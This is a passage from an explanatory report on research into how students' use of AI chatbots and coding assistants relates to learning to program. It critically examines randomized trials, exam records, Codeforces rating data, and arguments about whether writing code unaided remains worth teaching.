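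Heavy users don't necessarily care less about learning. Varone, Fudge and colleagues (2026), in *Motivations for Using AI Tools in an Introductory Programming Class*, studied an American Python course for students who weren't majoring in computer science. In the logs, each extra point of intrinsic motivation (enjoying programming for its own sake) on a seven-point scale was associated with about 25% more sessions with the course's chatbot, though this result was only marginally significant. Each extra point of extrinsic motivation, such as wanting a grade or a job, was associated with 39% fewer sessions. The researchers had expected intrinsically motivated students to avoid the chatbot and extrinsically motivated students to use it as a shortcut.

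Among the 33 students who used the chatbot, use had almost no correlation with midterm grades (0.03 for messages and 0.09 for sessions). The motivation results come from only 26 students, who could also have used other chatbots that the researchers couldn't see. Another reason for caution about surveys like Choudhuri's is that what students said about their AI use barely matched the logs (a correlation of 0.086), and one student who reported never using AI had logged several sessions.

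Varone and colleagues then began sorting the messages by purpose. In about half, students were trying to get the work done, for example by pasting in a whole problem, and in about a third they asked for help with understanding. Students had clearly lower midterm grades if more of their messages were attempts to get the work done, and higher grades if more were requests for help with understanding. This analysis is preliminary, and weaker students may have asked for answers because they already did not understand the material.

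## What exams and practice records show over semesters and years

Most of the experiments described so far lasted between an hour and a few weeks, but people take years to become good programmers. If students lose practice by delegating work to models, the loss should show up in exam results and practice records over longer periods. Researchers have studied such records from university courses and from a website where programmers compete. In most cases the people in the records chose how much to use a model, so it is hard to tell whether the model caused the differences between them. Two large trials avoided part of this problem by randomly choosing which students to offer a model.

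### Offering GPT-4 to a large online class

In spring 2023, Nie, Chandak and colleagues ran a trial in Code in Place, a free six-week online course for beginners (*The GPT Surprise*). They randomly chose 3,581 of the 5,831 students still active after the first week to get a chat window with GPT-4 inside the course website, and told them about it by email. The other 2,250 got neither the window nor the email. Nine days later, the course invited everyone to take an optional four-hour exam with five coding problems.

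| | Offered GPT-4 | Not offered GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 44.1% | 48.5% |
| Finished the homework in week 6 | 45.2% | 49.8% |
| Attended the class in week 6 | 58.8% | 61.6% |
| Average exam score of those who took it | 87.0 | 86.1 |

The drops in exam-taking and homework were statistically significant, but the drop in attendance wasn't. Only 14.2% of the students with the chat window used it before the exam.

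Other new features in the same course had made students more active, so it is surprising that an optional tool put them off. Nie and colleagues suggest that some students heard what GPT-4 could do and doubted that they would ever get a programming job. Others may have distrusted AI, or left the course to learn from ChatGPT directly. The gap in exam-taking was widest among people aged 23 to 40, who are the most likely to be looking for work, but that is weak evidence that worries about jobs caused it. Among students from the least developed countries, 42.3% of the 111 who were offered GPT-4 took the exam, compared with 27.5% of the 69 who weren't. After correction for the number of comparisons, that reversal could easily be due to chance.

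Laboratory experiments can't detect this kind of harm because participants rarely leave halfway through. University students can't leave as easily as people taking a free course, but they can skip classes and optional exercises.

### The effect of an offer and the effect on those who accept it

The students who used GPT-4 scored 88.4 on average, compared with 86.1 for the group that wasn't offered it. The users had attended more classes before the trial began, so they might have scored higher even without GPT-4.

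A safer comparison is between everyone who was offered GPT-4 and everyone who wasn't, whether or not they used it, because the offers were made at random. This difference, called the intention-to-treat effect, was a gain of 0.91 points among the students who took the exam, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 1.9.

That average is diluted, because most students ignored the offer. About 318 of the 1,579 students in the offered group who took the exam had used GPT-4, which is 20%. If the offer made no difference to the other 80%, the whole gain must have come from the users:

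effect on users = effect of the offer ÷ share who used it = 0.91 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 4.5 points

The calculation works even though nobody knows which students in the other group would have used GPT-4 if offered it, because random assignment should put about the same share of such students in both groups.

Nie and colleagues report nearly the same figure, 4.49, from the students who took the exam. When they also estimated scores for the students who didn't take it, they got 6.86 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.1. That is a moderate benefit (about 0.4 standard deviations), but it wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The estimated effect of the offer in that analysis was 0.67 points, and 0.67 ÷ 0.142 is only about 4.7, so the rest of the 6.86 comes from the statistical modelling.

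All these figures assume that the offer affected exam scores only through the use of GPT-4. The researchers find this reasonable, but the fall in exam-taking casts doubt on it. If the offer had discouraged only the students who used GPT-4, their rate of taking the exam would have had to fall by about 30 points (4.3 ÷ 0.142), from 93% to the 62% the researchers recorded. Hardly any group in a course like this would have a rate of 93%, so the email itself probably discouraged some students who never opened the chat window.

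Those absences could account for the whole gain. The drop in exam-taking from 48.5% to 44.1% suggests that the offer kept away about one in 11 of the students who would otherwise have taken the exam. If those students would have averaged 77, their absence would raise the group's average from 86.1 to 87.0 without anyone learning more. Scores had a standard deviation of about 20, so 77 would be an ordinary result for students less committed to the course.

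The exam was also an imperfect test of what students could do unaided. Half of those who took it scored about 96 or higher, which leaves little room to detect a benefit, and the researchers couldn't check whether anyone used ChatGPT during it. They had set up the course's chat window to avoid giving homework answers. Students tried to get answers in only 1–4% of conversations, and most often asked for a concept to be clarified. The trial therefore tests the use of a chatbot to complement students' own work, and has little bearing on students who delegate that work.

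### A course tutor at the University of Maryland

The Maryland trial ran through the fall 2025 semester and covered courses in the sciences, social sciences, humanities and education. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors, who had 2,379 students in total, to teach with or without an AI tutor on the course website. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and used materials the instructor chose. Instructors could set it either to explain things directly or to act more like a tutor.

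In sections of the same course, students with the tutor got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. With a gap that size, the average student with the tutor would do better than about 36% of those without it. Across all the courses, the drop was 0.29 standard deviations, which was significant only at the 10% level. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to go to university as for other students.

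Students with the tutor were also active on the course website on fewer days (by 0.51 standard deviations) and took much less part in online activities such as discussions, quizzes and assignment submissions (by 0.90 standard deviations). Students who used the tutor were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructor fewer questions.

These drops may explain the lower grades even if students understood the material just as well, since skipping quizzes would lower final grades if these activities counted towards them. But students who skip quizzes also miss practice, so they may have learned less. Giving both groups the same supervised exam would help to separate the effect of lost marks from that of reduced learning.

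The number of instructors matters more here than the number of students because an instructor usually grades all their students similarly. A few strict graders in the tutor group could lower its average a good deal. Comparing sections of the same course reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The students without the tutor also had access to AI. By October 2025 more than half of American students in Gallup's survey used it for coursework at least weekly. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding an official tutor when most students already had a chatbot. About 74% of requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. Because the 74% combines explanations with solutions, it doesn't show how much of their work students delegated.

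Both trials show that offering an AI tool can make students less active in a course. Their results on marks differ, but the Code in Place trial measured an optional exam after nine days, while the Maryland trial measured grades in many subjects after a semester. The Maryland result is a better guide to ordinary university courses, though the Code in Place result is more directly about programming.

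### How a harmless model can look harmful

Studies in which students choose how much to use models usually find that heavier users get lower marks. That could be because weaker students use models more (reverse causation).

Imagine a class of 100 students, half weaker and half stronger. On a supervised exam the weaker students average 50 and the stronger ones 80, and using a model doesn't change anyone's mark. The weaker students find the exercises hard, so 40 of them use a model heavily, while only 10 of the stronger students do.

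| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker students (average mark 50) | 40 | 10 |
| Stronger students (average mark 80) | 10 | 40 |
| Average mark of the whole group | 56 | 74 |

Heavy users score 18 points lower, although the model did no harm. If the researchers knew exactly which students were weak and which were strong, they would find no gap between heavy and light users within each half of the class.

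In practice, researchers have only an imperfect sign of ability, such as earlier grades. Suppose earlier grades correctly place 80% of students in the weaker or stronger half. Of the 50 students with low earlier grades, 40 are weak and 10 are strong. The heavy users among them are 32 weak students and two strong ones, with an average score of about 52. The light users are eight weak and eight strong students, with an average of 65. The gap is 13 points, the same as among students with high earlier grades. Adjusting for earlier grades has therefore shrunk the gap from 18 points to 13, but the remaining gap is still due to differences in ability.

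The bias can also go the other way. If keen students use models more, as they did in Code in Place, their good marks can hide harm.

Random assignment rules out both kinds of bias, and therefore reverse causation, when the Code in Place and Maryland trials compare students who were offered a tool with students who weren't. Reverse causation remains possible when they compare users with non-users, as in Maryland's finding that tutor users asked instructors fewer questions.

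The next best evidence comes from following the same people over time. Comparing students' marks before and after they started using a model accounts for some students always having been weak, but not for students who started because they had begun to fall behind. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Stromberg, Lei and Wu compared changes over 30 months among 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils who took up AI at different times. They estimated that taking up AI raised homework scores by 18% but lowered scores on monthly closed-book exams by 20%.

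### Exam results in Estonia and Norway

At the University of Tartu in Estonia, Marina Lepp and Joosep Kaimre asked 231 first-year students in a compulsory object-oriented programming course how often they used AI. According to Petrova (2025), in *Frequent AI chatbot use associated with lower grades among computer science students*, the students answered in the eighth week, and the researchers compared their answers with their scores on two programming tests and the final exam, and with their total course points. Students who used chatbots more often tended to do worse on all four measures.

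Nearly 80% of the students had used a chatbot for the course, but about half of these had used one only once or a few times, and about 5% used one every week. They mostly used chatbots to find errors and explain code, and less often to generate whole solutions. Students delegating every exercise therefore can't be the main reason for the correlation.

Frequent users also said that they struggled less with homework, tried fewer ways of solving each problem and asked teaching assistants for help less often. The first two would be signs of lost practice if the chatbot had caused them. But the correlation between chatbot use and marks was strongest for the first programming test. If harm from missed practice had built up over the semester, the correlation should probably have been stronger on the later tests. A stable difference in ability, or a poor start that led students to seek help, fits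 the pattern better. *Frequent use of artificial intelligence may hinder students' academic performance*, a Research in Estonia article that the university supplied, also gives the possible explanation that struggling students used AI more.

Researchers at NTNU, a university in Trondheim, Norway, studied 160 first-year students in three programming courses in spring 2026. They had a better test and some information about students' backgrounds. According to Forskning.no's *Studenter som ikke brukte KI, presterte best på eksamen* (2026), students could use AI for coding, explanations and debugging during the semester, but had to program without it in the exam.

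*Begynte å bruke KI i 2022* (Toftaker and Egge, 2026) reports results for three groups of students. In the table, a grade of D counts as 3, a C as 4 and a B as 5. The last column adjusts for gender, parents' education, school grades and programming competence.

| AI use | Share of students | Average exam grade | Gap from non-users | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned to AI first and found it hard to work without | 13% | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
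| Used AI less | 74% | 4.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Didn't use AI | 13% | 5.1 | – | – |

The difference between a B and a D is large, and the gaps remained statistically significant after adjustment. Unlike most studies in this report, this one gave students an exam without AI at the end of a real semester of programming.

But adjustment shrank the gaps by about a quarter, almost exactly as much as in the imaginary class where the model did no harm. AI may still have done harm at NTNU, but a gap of this kind can survive adjustment even if AI has no effect, because school grades and earlier programming experience only partly capture how well a student will cope with the course.

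The study's definition of heavy use makes this more likely, because a student who finds it hard to work without AI may well find the work itself hard. The researchers also found that students who considered the subject difficult often used AI in less suitable ways. They say the study shows a correlation and doesn't prove that AI caused the lower grades. The two extreme groups had only about 21 students each, and the study has not yet been published.

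Thomas Østerlie, who leads the project, told Norway's public broadcaster, NRK, that the project began because grades in NTNU's programming courses had fallen considerably since AI arrived in 2022. Weaker students choosing to use AI can't explain a fall in a whole course's grades. But other things changed in those years, including who enrolled, and many of the students had spent part of their schooling in the pandemic.

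### Ten semesters of the same assignment

*Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs* (Zhang, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) compares year groups on an assignment that stayed the same for years, which makes the comparison more reliable. The assignment comes from a cloud computing course at Carnegie Mellon University, taken mostly by graduate students. Students have to find the most influential users in a network of Twitter accounts, which can take as few as 40 new lines of code. They can submit as often as they like, and an automatic checker marks each attempt immediately. The study covers 2,066 submissions from 721 enrolments between fall 2020 and spring 2025, with half of the semesters before ChatGPT and half after. The course banned AI for this task throughout.

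The researchers counted how many lines each student changed from one submission to the next. In the rainfall program, a student who notices that `r > 0` should be `r >= 0` changes one line. A model asked to fix the same fault may also rename variables, add comments and rearrange the loop, changing a dozen lines. Large changes between submissions are therefore a possible sign of AI use.

From fall 2022 to spring 2025, the average number of lines changed per submission roughly tripled. Final programs also got longer, and the median number of submissions rose from two to three. The timing is good evidence, but not proof, that many students were using models despite the ban. Students could also have copied solutions from people who had taken the course earlier.

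The evidence on learning is much weaker. None of the marks comes from an unaided test, and nearly everyone got full marks on the task, before and after ChatGPT. Scores on individual projects fell slightly, but the median stayed at about 94% of the maximum. Scores on the team project rose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI acted as an extra team member and hid what each student could do.

Students who changed more lines between submissions also had slightly lower scores on individual projects (a correlation of −0.16). But the same correlation existed before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't fully explain it. Students who don't understand a task may rewrite large parts of a program hoping it will work, whether or not they use a model.

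The researchers also found that students' scores improved less per submission in recent semesters, and treat this as a sign that students were learning less. A simpler explanation is that language models wrote good first attempts, which would lower the measure whatever their effect on learning. The measure adds up a student's improvements after the first submission and divides the total by the number of submissions. A student who scores 40 and then 100 gets (100 − 40) ÷ 2 = 30, while a student who starts higher, scoring 70, 70 and then 100, gets (100 − 70) ÷ 3 = 10.

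### Inferring AI use on Codeforces

The longest record comes from Codeforces, a website where people practise programming problems and compete in contests. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, which also summarises the patent lawyers' experiment, Yao followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025. Contest results determine each user's rating, much as in chess, so the records show who improved relative to other users.

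Codeforces doesn't record whether anyone uses AI, so Yao inferred it from three features of practice submissions: the share of problems solved on the first attempt, the median number of attempts per solved problem, and the share of submissions that were quick retries (within 30 minutes of a failure). Two invented users, each solving four problems, illustrate the method.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
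| Attempts needed for the four problems | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| Problems solved on the first attempt | 25% | 75% |
| Median attempts | 2.5 | 1 |
| Quick retries | 5 of 10 submissions | 0 of 5 submissions |

User A's record looks like that of someone writing and debugging a program by hand, while User B's looks like that of someone submitting generated code that usually works. According to Yao, quick retries are missing because most generated solutions leave nothing to fix and people are slow to debug code they didn't write. Yao then uses a statistical method to combine the three features, with roughly equal weights, into one score called the "AI-prompt signature". A higher score means that practice looks more like AI use.

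One weakness of the method is that User B might simply test programs carefully before submitting them. The score probably isn't just a measure of skill, because Yao found that, before AI tools existed, users with higher ratings had slightly lower scores. The quick-retry feature is more doubtful. Most of the students Lin and colleagues interviewed about programming projects pasted error messages back into the chat until the code worked. On Codeforces, that habit would produce many quick retries and make a heavy AI user look like someone working alone.

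### Rating gains with and without an AI-free hurdle

Yao compared each user's average rating before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with their average from December 2022 to the end of 2025. The analysis allowed for earlier ratings and covered the 6,690 users who kept practising. It separated the 1,407 who had appeared at the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams or the International Olympiad in Informatics for school pupils from the other 5,283, who had no known link to either contest. Contestants must qualify for these finals, which are supervised, with no access to AI.

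Among users with no link to the contests, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, which is about 6% of the 300-point average gain across all users. Among the finalists, the difference was about 4 points and could easily be due to chance.

An 18-point gap is small. On the usual chess rating scale, a player rated 18 points above an opponent can expect to score about 53%. The gap is also less than a tenth of the standard deviation of users' rating gains. If AI use caused the gap, the average could combine larger losses among people who delegate their work to AI with gains among people who don't.

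Yao divided users into generations by the date of their first rated contest. The table shows the results, converted to rating points per standard deviation of the score.

| First rated contest | Users | Difference in rating gain, other users | Difference in rating gain, finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | 1,616 | −6 | −4 |
| 2019 to June 2021 | 3,861 | −16 | 0 |
| After Copilot's launch in June 2021, to 2024 | 1,213 | −34 | +20 |

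The score is hardly linked to rating gains among people who learned before AI tools existed. The link is strongest among people who entered once Copilot was available and never reached the finals. This roughly fits never-skilling, because the loss appears among people who were still building their skill when the tools arrived. The +20 estimate for recent finalists is too imprecise to be of much use, since it comes from 260 people and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −30 to +71.

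Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds filter out people who have AI solve their practice problems, so the finalists who practise with AI mostly use it to support their own work. A separate analysis of ICPC results fits this account. Among recent entrants who reached the finals in 2023–2025, those whose practice had shifted further towards the signature were on teams that solved slightly more problems. Each standard deviation of shift was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved, when teams solved 4.8 on average. But this estimate comes from 67 people, each of whom shared a team score with two others. The p-value is 0.028 in Yao's main analysis and rises to 0.18 with a more cautious calculation of the uncertainty.

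Finalists also differ from other users in ways unrelated to a filter. University contestants often train with coaches and teammates, which could protect them from the effects of poor practice habits. Finalists were also more likely to stop practising on Codeforces and so drop out of the analysis (43%, compared with 34% of other users). When Yao relaxed the activity requirement to include more of them, a higher score was associated with a significantly smaller rating gain among finalists too. The absence of a link among people who passed AI-free rounds is therefore much less certain than the link among everyone else.

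### What the signature can't show

The change in practice style doesn't match the arrival of AI very well. Recent entrants solved more problems on the first attempt than older ones. But when Yao compared users at the same stage of their careers, recent entrants' practice looked no different from that of people who joined between 2019 and mid-2021. Established users also didn't change their habits suddenly when ChatGPT came out. The gap between recent entrants and the oldest group was largest on fairly hard problems and absent on the easiest ones, where AI would have been most reliable at the time. Yao accepts that AI alone doesn't explain the shift.

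Even if the signature does reflect AI use, it can't distinguish submitting generated code from planning a solution with a model's help, because both may lead to success on the first attempt. Yao infers the kind of use from who passed the qualifying rounds, and didn't observe what anyone asked a model to do.

The link also appears only in comparisons between people. Users with a higher score after ChatGPT's release gained less, but users whose own practice had shifted further towards the signature showed no clear shortfall. If a change in habits caused the harm, the people who changed most should have gained least. The result fits better with a lasting difference between people, such as ambition or how hard the problems they choose are. Someone who sticks to easy problems would solve more of them on the first attempt and improve more slowly, even without AI. Adjusting for how much people practised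 didn't change the gap between finalists and other users, but this doesn't account for how difficult their practice was.

Reverse causation is therefore harder to rule out than the size of the study suggests. Controlling for earlier ratings accounts for people who were already weaker in 2022, but not for people who would have improved more slowly afterwards anyway and turned to AI because they were stuck.

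Codeforces ratings are not an unaided test either, because the contests are unsupervised. The site had no rule against using AI in them until September 2024, and it can't enforce the rule it has now. People who delegate to AI when they practice may also do so in contests, which would raise their ratings and hide some of the harm. Ratings are also relative, so they wouldn't fall if AI made everyone a worse programmer by the same amount.

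Codeforces users are also far from beginners. Yao included users without a link to the finals only if they had reached a rating of at least 1,400, and by then they could write loops easily. If AI stops some people from learning to write their first programs, those people would not appear in these records.

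## Whether students still need to write code unaided

Students who delegate their exercises to AI lose something only if the ability to write code unaided is still worth having, which is less obvious than it was a few years ago. A committee at MIT (2026) reported in August that AI could produce credible answers to almost any written assignment in the university's undergraduate curriculum, including coding. Students in one advanced software engineering course used to have time only for small and somewhat unrealistic projects, but with AI coding tools they can now build software of nearly production quality in a semester. The committee asked whether most MIT students need to be able to write complex programs by hand, and left the answer to instructors and departments.

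### Teaching other skills instead

There is a reasonable case that students don't need to write code unaided. Programmers increasingly get their code from a model and spend their time on the work that comes before and after it. For the rainfall problem, someone has to specify what should happen when there are no valid readings and test the program on awkward lists, such as one that contains only the marker. In a larger program, someone also has to divide the work into parts and review what the model produces. Few adults still do long division, and a course that drilled it for a semester would have less time for statistics. On this view, a semester of writing loops similarly leaves less time for learning these other skills.

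Vadaparty, Smith and colleagues think writing code from scratch now matters less. Their paper, *Evaluating CS1-LLM* (2026), describes an introductory course built around GitHub Copilot. *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)*, by Ellis, Farghally and colleagues (2026), cites a white paper in which two American computing research bodies urged teachers to emphasise breaking problems into parts and testing code. Shen and Tamkin likewise expect remembering syntax to matter less than designing whole systems, and their quiz had no code-writing questions.

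But these skills may be hard to learn without writing code. A student thinks of testing a list that contains only the marker because they know the program divides by a count that can be zero. Beginners often find this out when a program of their own crashes.

### Judging a model's code and taking over from it

Overklift and Zaidman (2026) take the opposite view in *Pragmatic Use of Generative AI in an Introductory Programming Course*, arguing that people need deep knowledge of programming to use a model's code safely. They teach Java to about 500 first-year students at Delft University of Technology, and in 2025 they tried to convince their students of this by showing them ChatGPT's mistakes in class.

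One example concerned equality. A Java programmer can write an `equals` method to define when two objects count as the same, and Java's rules require it to be symmetric: if a equals b, then b must equal a. Overklift and Zaidman asked ChatGPT for a class called Person with such a method. It used a test called `instanceof`, which accepts any Person, including special kinds such as Student. If Student has a similar `equals` method of its own, the results are:

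```
Person p = new Person("Ada", 20);
Student s = new Student("Ada", 20, 5501);
p.equals(s)    // true:  s is a kind of Person
s.equals(p)    // false: p is not a Student
```

The program compiles without a warning. Overklift and Zaidman prefer a stricter test, `getClass`, which accepts only objects of exactly the same class.

This is a good example of a fault a beginner would miss, but weaker evidence that reviewers must be able to write code. A student has to know the symmetry rule and what `instanceof` accepts to spot it, but could learn both by reading and testing programs. Java programmers also disagree about the remedy, because with `getClass` a Student can never equal a Person, even when the program should treat them as the same.

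Overklift and Zaidman also had ChatGPT do an old programming exam and marked the result with their own scheme. It scored about 6.7 out of 10. The program compiled, but it had repeated code, too few tests and a mistake in a formula. They concluded that a course in "vibe coding", in which people accept generated code without much scrutiny, shouldn't replace the introductory course. But they ran these tests with the ChatGPT of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Newer models may not make the same mistakes, so the argument for learning to program can't depend on those mistakes for long.

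A more durable version of the argument is that somebody has to take over when the model fails, as Bainbridge's plant operators had to. If a model fails five times to fix a bug, the programmer has to write the fix. Yao argues that losing routine skills looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable, but not on tasks beyond AI's abilities, where it takes human expertise to catch its errors. This is a strong argument for training some people to a high level, but it is weaker for a biology student who will only need short scripts to tidy up data and can check the output against a few cases worked out by hand. MIT's committee was therefore right to ask about most of its students rather than all of them.

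### Writing code in order to understand it

Writing code could also be worth keeping as an exercise, even if nobody does it at work. Chung (2026), in *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era*, argues that students come to really understand an algorithm by implementing and testing it. If so, the exercises are useful however good models become, just as pupils gain from writing essays that nobody will publish.

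This is partly why Vadaparty and colleagues kept some writing from scratch in their course. They suggest it may help students form a mental picture of what the computer does as a program runs. They also wanted students to be ready for later courses that don't allow AI. But they say it is not yet clear how important writing code is as a way of learning, and they call for research on it.

The argument that students should write code unaided because it teaches understanding is the one that progress in AI weakens least, but it needs evidence that writing code teaches understanding better than other exercises do. The experiments on comprehension didn't compare writing a program with spending the same time on tracing, explaining and debugging. In the older LISP experiments, people who practised reading code got much better at reading it. If understanding is the goal, a course of demanding reading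 exercises might work about as well. Students would still have to do those exercises themselves, because a model can trace and explain a loop as easily as it can write one.

### Compilers, calculators and chess computers

People who expect hand-written code to disappear often point to compilers, the programs that translate languages such as C into the instructions a processor runs. Most programmers once wrote in something close to those instructions, and hardly any do now. The comparison partly holds, because programmers stopped practising a difficult skill and went on to build much larger programs.

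The comparison between language models and compilers breaks down because a programming language is precise and English isn't. A C program specifies what happens at every step, so a programmer rarely has to read the compiler's output. The request "write a function that averages the rainfall readings" leaves open whether to skip negative values, when to stop and what to do with an empty list. Either the person settles these questions, which is a good part of writing the program, or the model's code settles them and someone has to check it. A model may also produce different code for the same request. For this reason, Overklift and Zaidman pointed their students to the code editor's built-in generator for methods such as `equals`, which always produces the same code.

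A calculator, like a compiler, does exactly what the user specifies. A pupil using one to work out how much paint a room needs must still decide what to multiply. A language model can take the whole problem as input and make that decision too. Schools also teach arithmetic before they let pupils rely on calculators, so even the comparison with calculators supports having beginners write some code by hand.

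Chess computers are a better comparison for learning, because chess players eventually have to play without the machine. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) covers over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games between 1970 and 2000. Players in Western Europe could buy chess computers from 1977, while players in the Soviet Union mostly couldn't until 1989. Before 1977 the two groups' ratings followed the same trend. Western players then pulled ahead, and the gap closed after 1989.

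On average, access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about 11 points. A player rated 11 points above an opponent can expect to score about 51.6%, so the gain was small. But Gaessler and Piezunka recorded only whether chess computers were on sale where players lived, not who used one, so the gain for actual users was probably larger.

Other things also changed in Western Europe in those years, but the computers are a likely cause because Western players' results improved more with white than with black. Early machines always opened in the same way, so people learned more by playing white, which moves first. Only players weaker than the machines of the time gained, and those with few chess events nearby gained most.

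Players with access to the computers were also worse at punishing a human opponent's blunders, because machines don't make careless mistakes. Students who mostly see correct generated code may likewise get little practice with bugs, which would fit the large gap on debugging questions in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

So training with a machine can build a skill that people then use alone. But as Yao points out, a chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to think of every move. That is close to complementary use. A coding assistant, by contrast, can produce working code for someone who doesn't understand the algorithm.

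Chess also doesn't show that unaided skill keeps its value, because unaided skill matters there only where the rules forbid computer help, and most employers have no such rule for programmers. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in ordinary tournaments, in "centaur" tournaments, where a person and a computer play as a team, and in tournaments between chess programs. It found that when players adopted AI, their traditional abilities no longer gave them a competitive advantage.

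### Could schools be training obsolete skills?

Peterson (2025) argues in *Training for Obsolescence?* that AI may push schools to teach more of the skills that it makes less valuable. In his economic model, a school planner sees that AI makes some skills easier to teach and moves teaching time towards them. If AI can also do that work cheaply for employers, wages for those skills fall, but the planner doesn't anticipate this. The mismatch between the skills schools teach and the skills employers value grows as firms use more AI. Programming is one of his main examples.

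Suppose an hour of teaching produces one unit of skill in either coding or system design, and each unit is worth 1 in future wages. An AI tutor then doubles what students learn from an hour of coding, so a curriculum planner adds coding hours. Meanwhile, AI coding tools cut the value of a unit of coding skill to a third. An hour of coding is now worth 2 × ⅓ ≈ 0.67 to the student, while an hour of system design is still worth 1, so the planner should have moved hours from coding to system design.

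The conclusion assumes that the skills AI helps to teach are also the ones it replaces. Peterson tested this by asking 20 educators how much AI would improve the teaching of various skills, then comparing their ratings with a language model's ranking of how easily AI could replace each skill at work. Across 90 skills, the two were moderately correlated (0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1). But the educators and the language model may simply share the common belief that machines are good at rule-bound skills, and neither the ratings nor the ranking was based on wage data. The planner in the model behind the conclusion also ignores the future, which is what MIT's committee was asking about.

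Parts of Peterson's argument support keeping some programming. He thinks basic coding knowledge could become more useful while intermediate skill loses value, in which case schools should teach either the basics or an advanced level. He also warns that AI may crowd out qualities such as persistence, which students develop by struggling with hard problems and which test scores don't measure. Even if a course teaches too much coding, its students gain from delegating the exercises to AI only if they spend the saved time on something more valuable.

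### Courses built around models

Some instructors have already reduced the amount of code that students write from scratch. Vadaparty and colleagues describe a ten-week introductory course at a large American research university. The course introduced Copilot in the first week and used it alongside Python throughout. Students did three open-ended projects with Copilot's help. The instructors encouraged them to do most of the homework without Copilot, but didn't forbid using it.

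The final exam included seven questions that researchers had used in introductory courses in several countries before language models were common. The students did about as well as the international average on most of them, and 11% better on the one where they had to explain a loop's purpose in their own words. Vadaparty and colleagues suggest that writing prompts and checking Copilot's code may have taught students to describe what code does.

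This is encouraging evidence about comprehension, but all seven questions asked students to trace or explain code, so they don't measure whether students could write programs as well as earlier classes did. The final exam did include four programs to write without Copilot, but Vadaparty and colleagues had no earlier results to compare them with. The comparison with an international average is also weak, because students at a selective university might have beaten that average even if they had learned in the usual way.

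The students' own comments are less reassuring. Asked an open question about how they had felt working with Copilot, 24% of 400 students halfway through the course and 25% of 315 at the end volunteered that they relied on it too much. About 14% at the end said it had got in the way of learning. One wrote that Copilot had done all the work and "I struggle to code without Copilot". Another expected to lack confidence without it "despite doing well in the course". Thirteen students said they had limited their use, and one had turned it off after two or three weeks.

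Vadaparty and colleagues ask why students felt bad about depending on a tool that the course had taught them to use, since nobody would worry about relying on a debugger. They suggest that banning Copilot from most of the exams made it look like a crutch, and that many students underestimated how much professionals use such tools. Both may be true, but unlike a debugger, Copilot can write the program, and students who say they can't code without it may be right.

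Marks on the Copilot projects showed little sign of such problems. Black, Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander students scored about 8 points lower than other students on the exams, after adjustment for income, earlier programming experience and other factors, but there was no significant gap on the projects. Vadaparty and colleagues conclude that projects reduce inequality. They also note that project marks bunched near the top of the scale, so Copilot may instead have raised nearly everyone's marks and hidden differences in what students had learned.

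Kataoka, Li and Matsuno (2026), in *Amplifiers or Equalizers?*, compared two years of a software engineering course in Japan in which third-year students had five weeks to build an application of their choice. In 2024, 48 students mostly used the free version of ChatGPT, and in 2025, 46 students mostly used a stronger paid version of Google's Gemini. The instructor measured each project's size in function points, which are based on what a program does for its users rather than its lines of code.

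| Project size (function points) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.6 | 30.1 |
| Median | 8.0 | 29.5 |
| Standard deviation | 7.1 | 17.2 |
| Standard deviation ÷ average | 0.74 | 0.57 |

The projects became about three times as large with the same instructors and course content. Both classes used models, so the change probably came mostly from the second class having better models. This is the strongest point in favour of building courses around models, because students who spend five weeks on basic features never get to the point where a program's overall design matters.

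Kataoka and colleagues also conclude that better models widened the gap between students, because the standard deviation of project size rose from 7.1 to 17.2. This is doubtful, because the standard deviation would have reached about 22 if every project had grown by the same proportion. Students therefore became more alike relative to the size of their projects.

They also graded students' programming skill on a six-level scale and ran 24 tests on each project. More skilled students built more reliable programs (a correlation of 0.39), but not significantly larger ones (0.16). This supports Overklift and Zaidman's view that knowledge of programming still matters when a model writes most of the code. However, skill accounted for only about 15% of the variation in reliability, and more skilled students may also have been more careful. The study had no unaided test, so it can't show what either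 class could do without a model.

### Tests without AI

If students do need to be able to write code unaided, or need any other skill that a model can imitate, a course has to test that skill without the model. Instructors have tried several ways of doing this, but there is very little evidence that any of them improves learning.

The simplest approach is to make supervised tests count for more. In fall 2025, Ellis and colleagues let the 442 students in a second programming course at Virginia Tech use language models on assignments. For each assignment, students had to acknowledge any help and accept that they were responsible for being able to do the work without it. Supervised tests rose from 35% to 55% of the grade, programming assignments fell from 45% to 25%, and students could retake each test a week later. A student who used a model to earn full marks on the assignments, got half marks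 on the tests, and earned full marks on the rest of the course would get 82.5% under the old weights and 72.5% under the new ones.

The instructors report that some students took the assignments more seriously after the first test. Visits to office hours rose from about 2.4 per student in the previous semester to 3.1, but students had to go there to see their marked tests, which could explain the increase. There was no comparison group. The tests were multiple choice, so they mostly checked comprehension.

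Chung gave students short quizzes on their own assignments in an advanced course on evolutionary computation and deep learning at Lawrence Technological University. Students could use AI on their programs, each of which counted for 2% of the grade, down from 5%. Soon after each deadline, they took a supervised closed-book quiz, usually worth 5%, with tasks such as "Explain lines 40-50" or filling in missing lines. Thirteen of the 14 students said the quizzes motivated them to read and understand the code.

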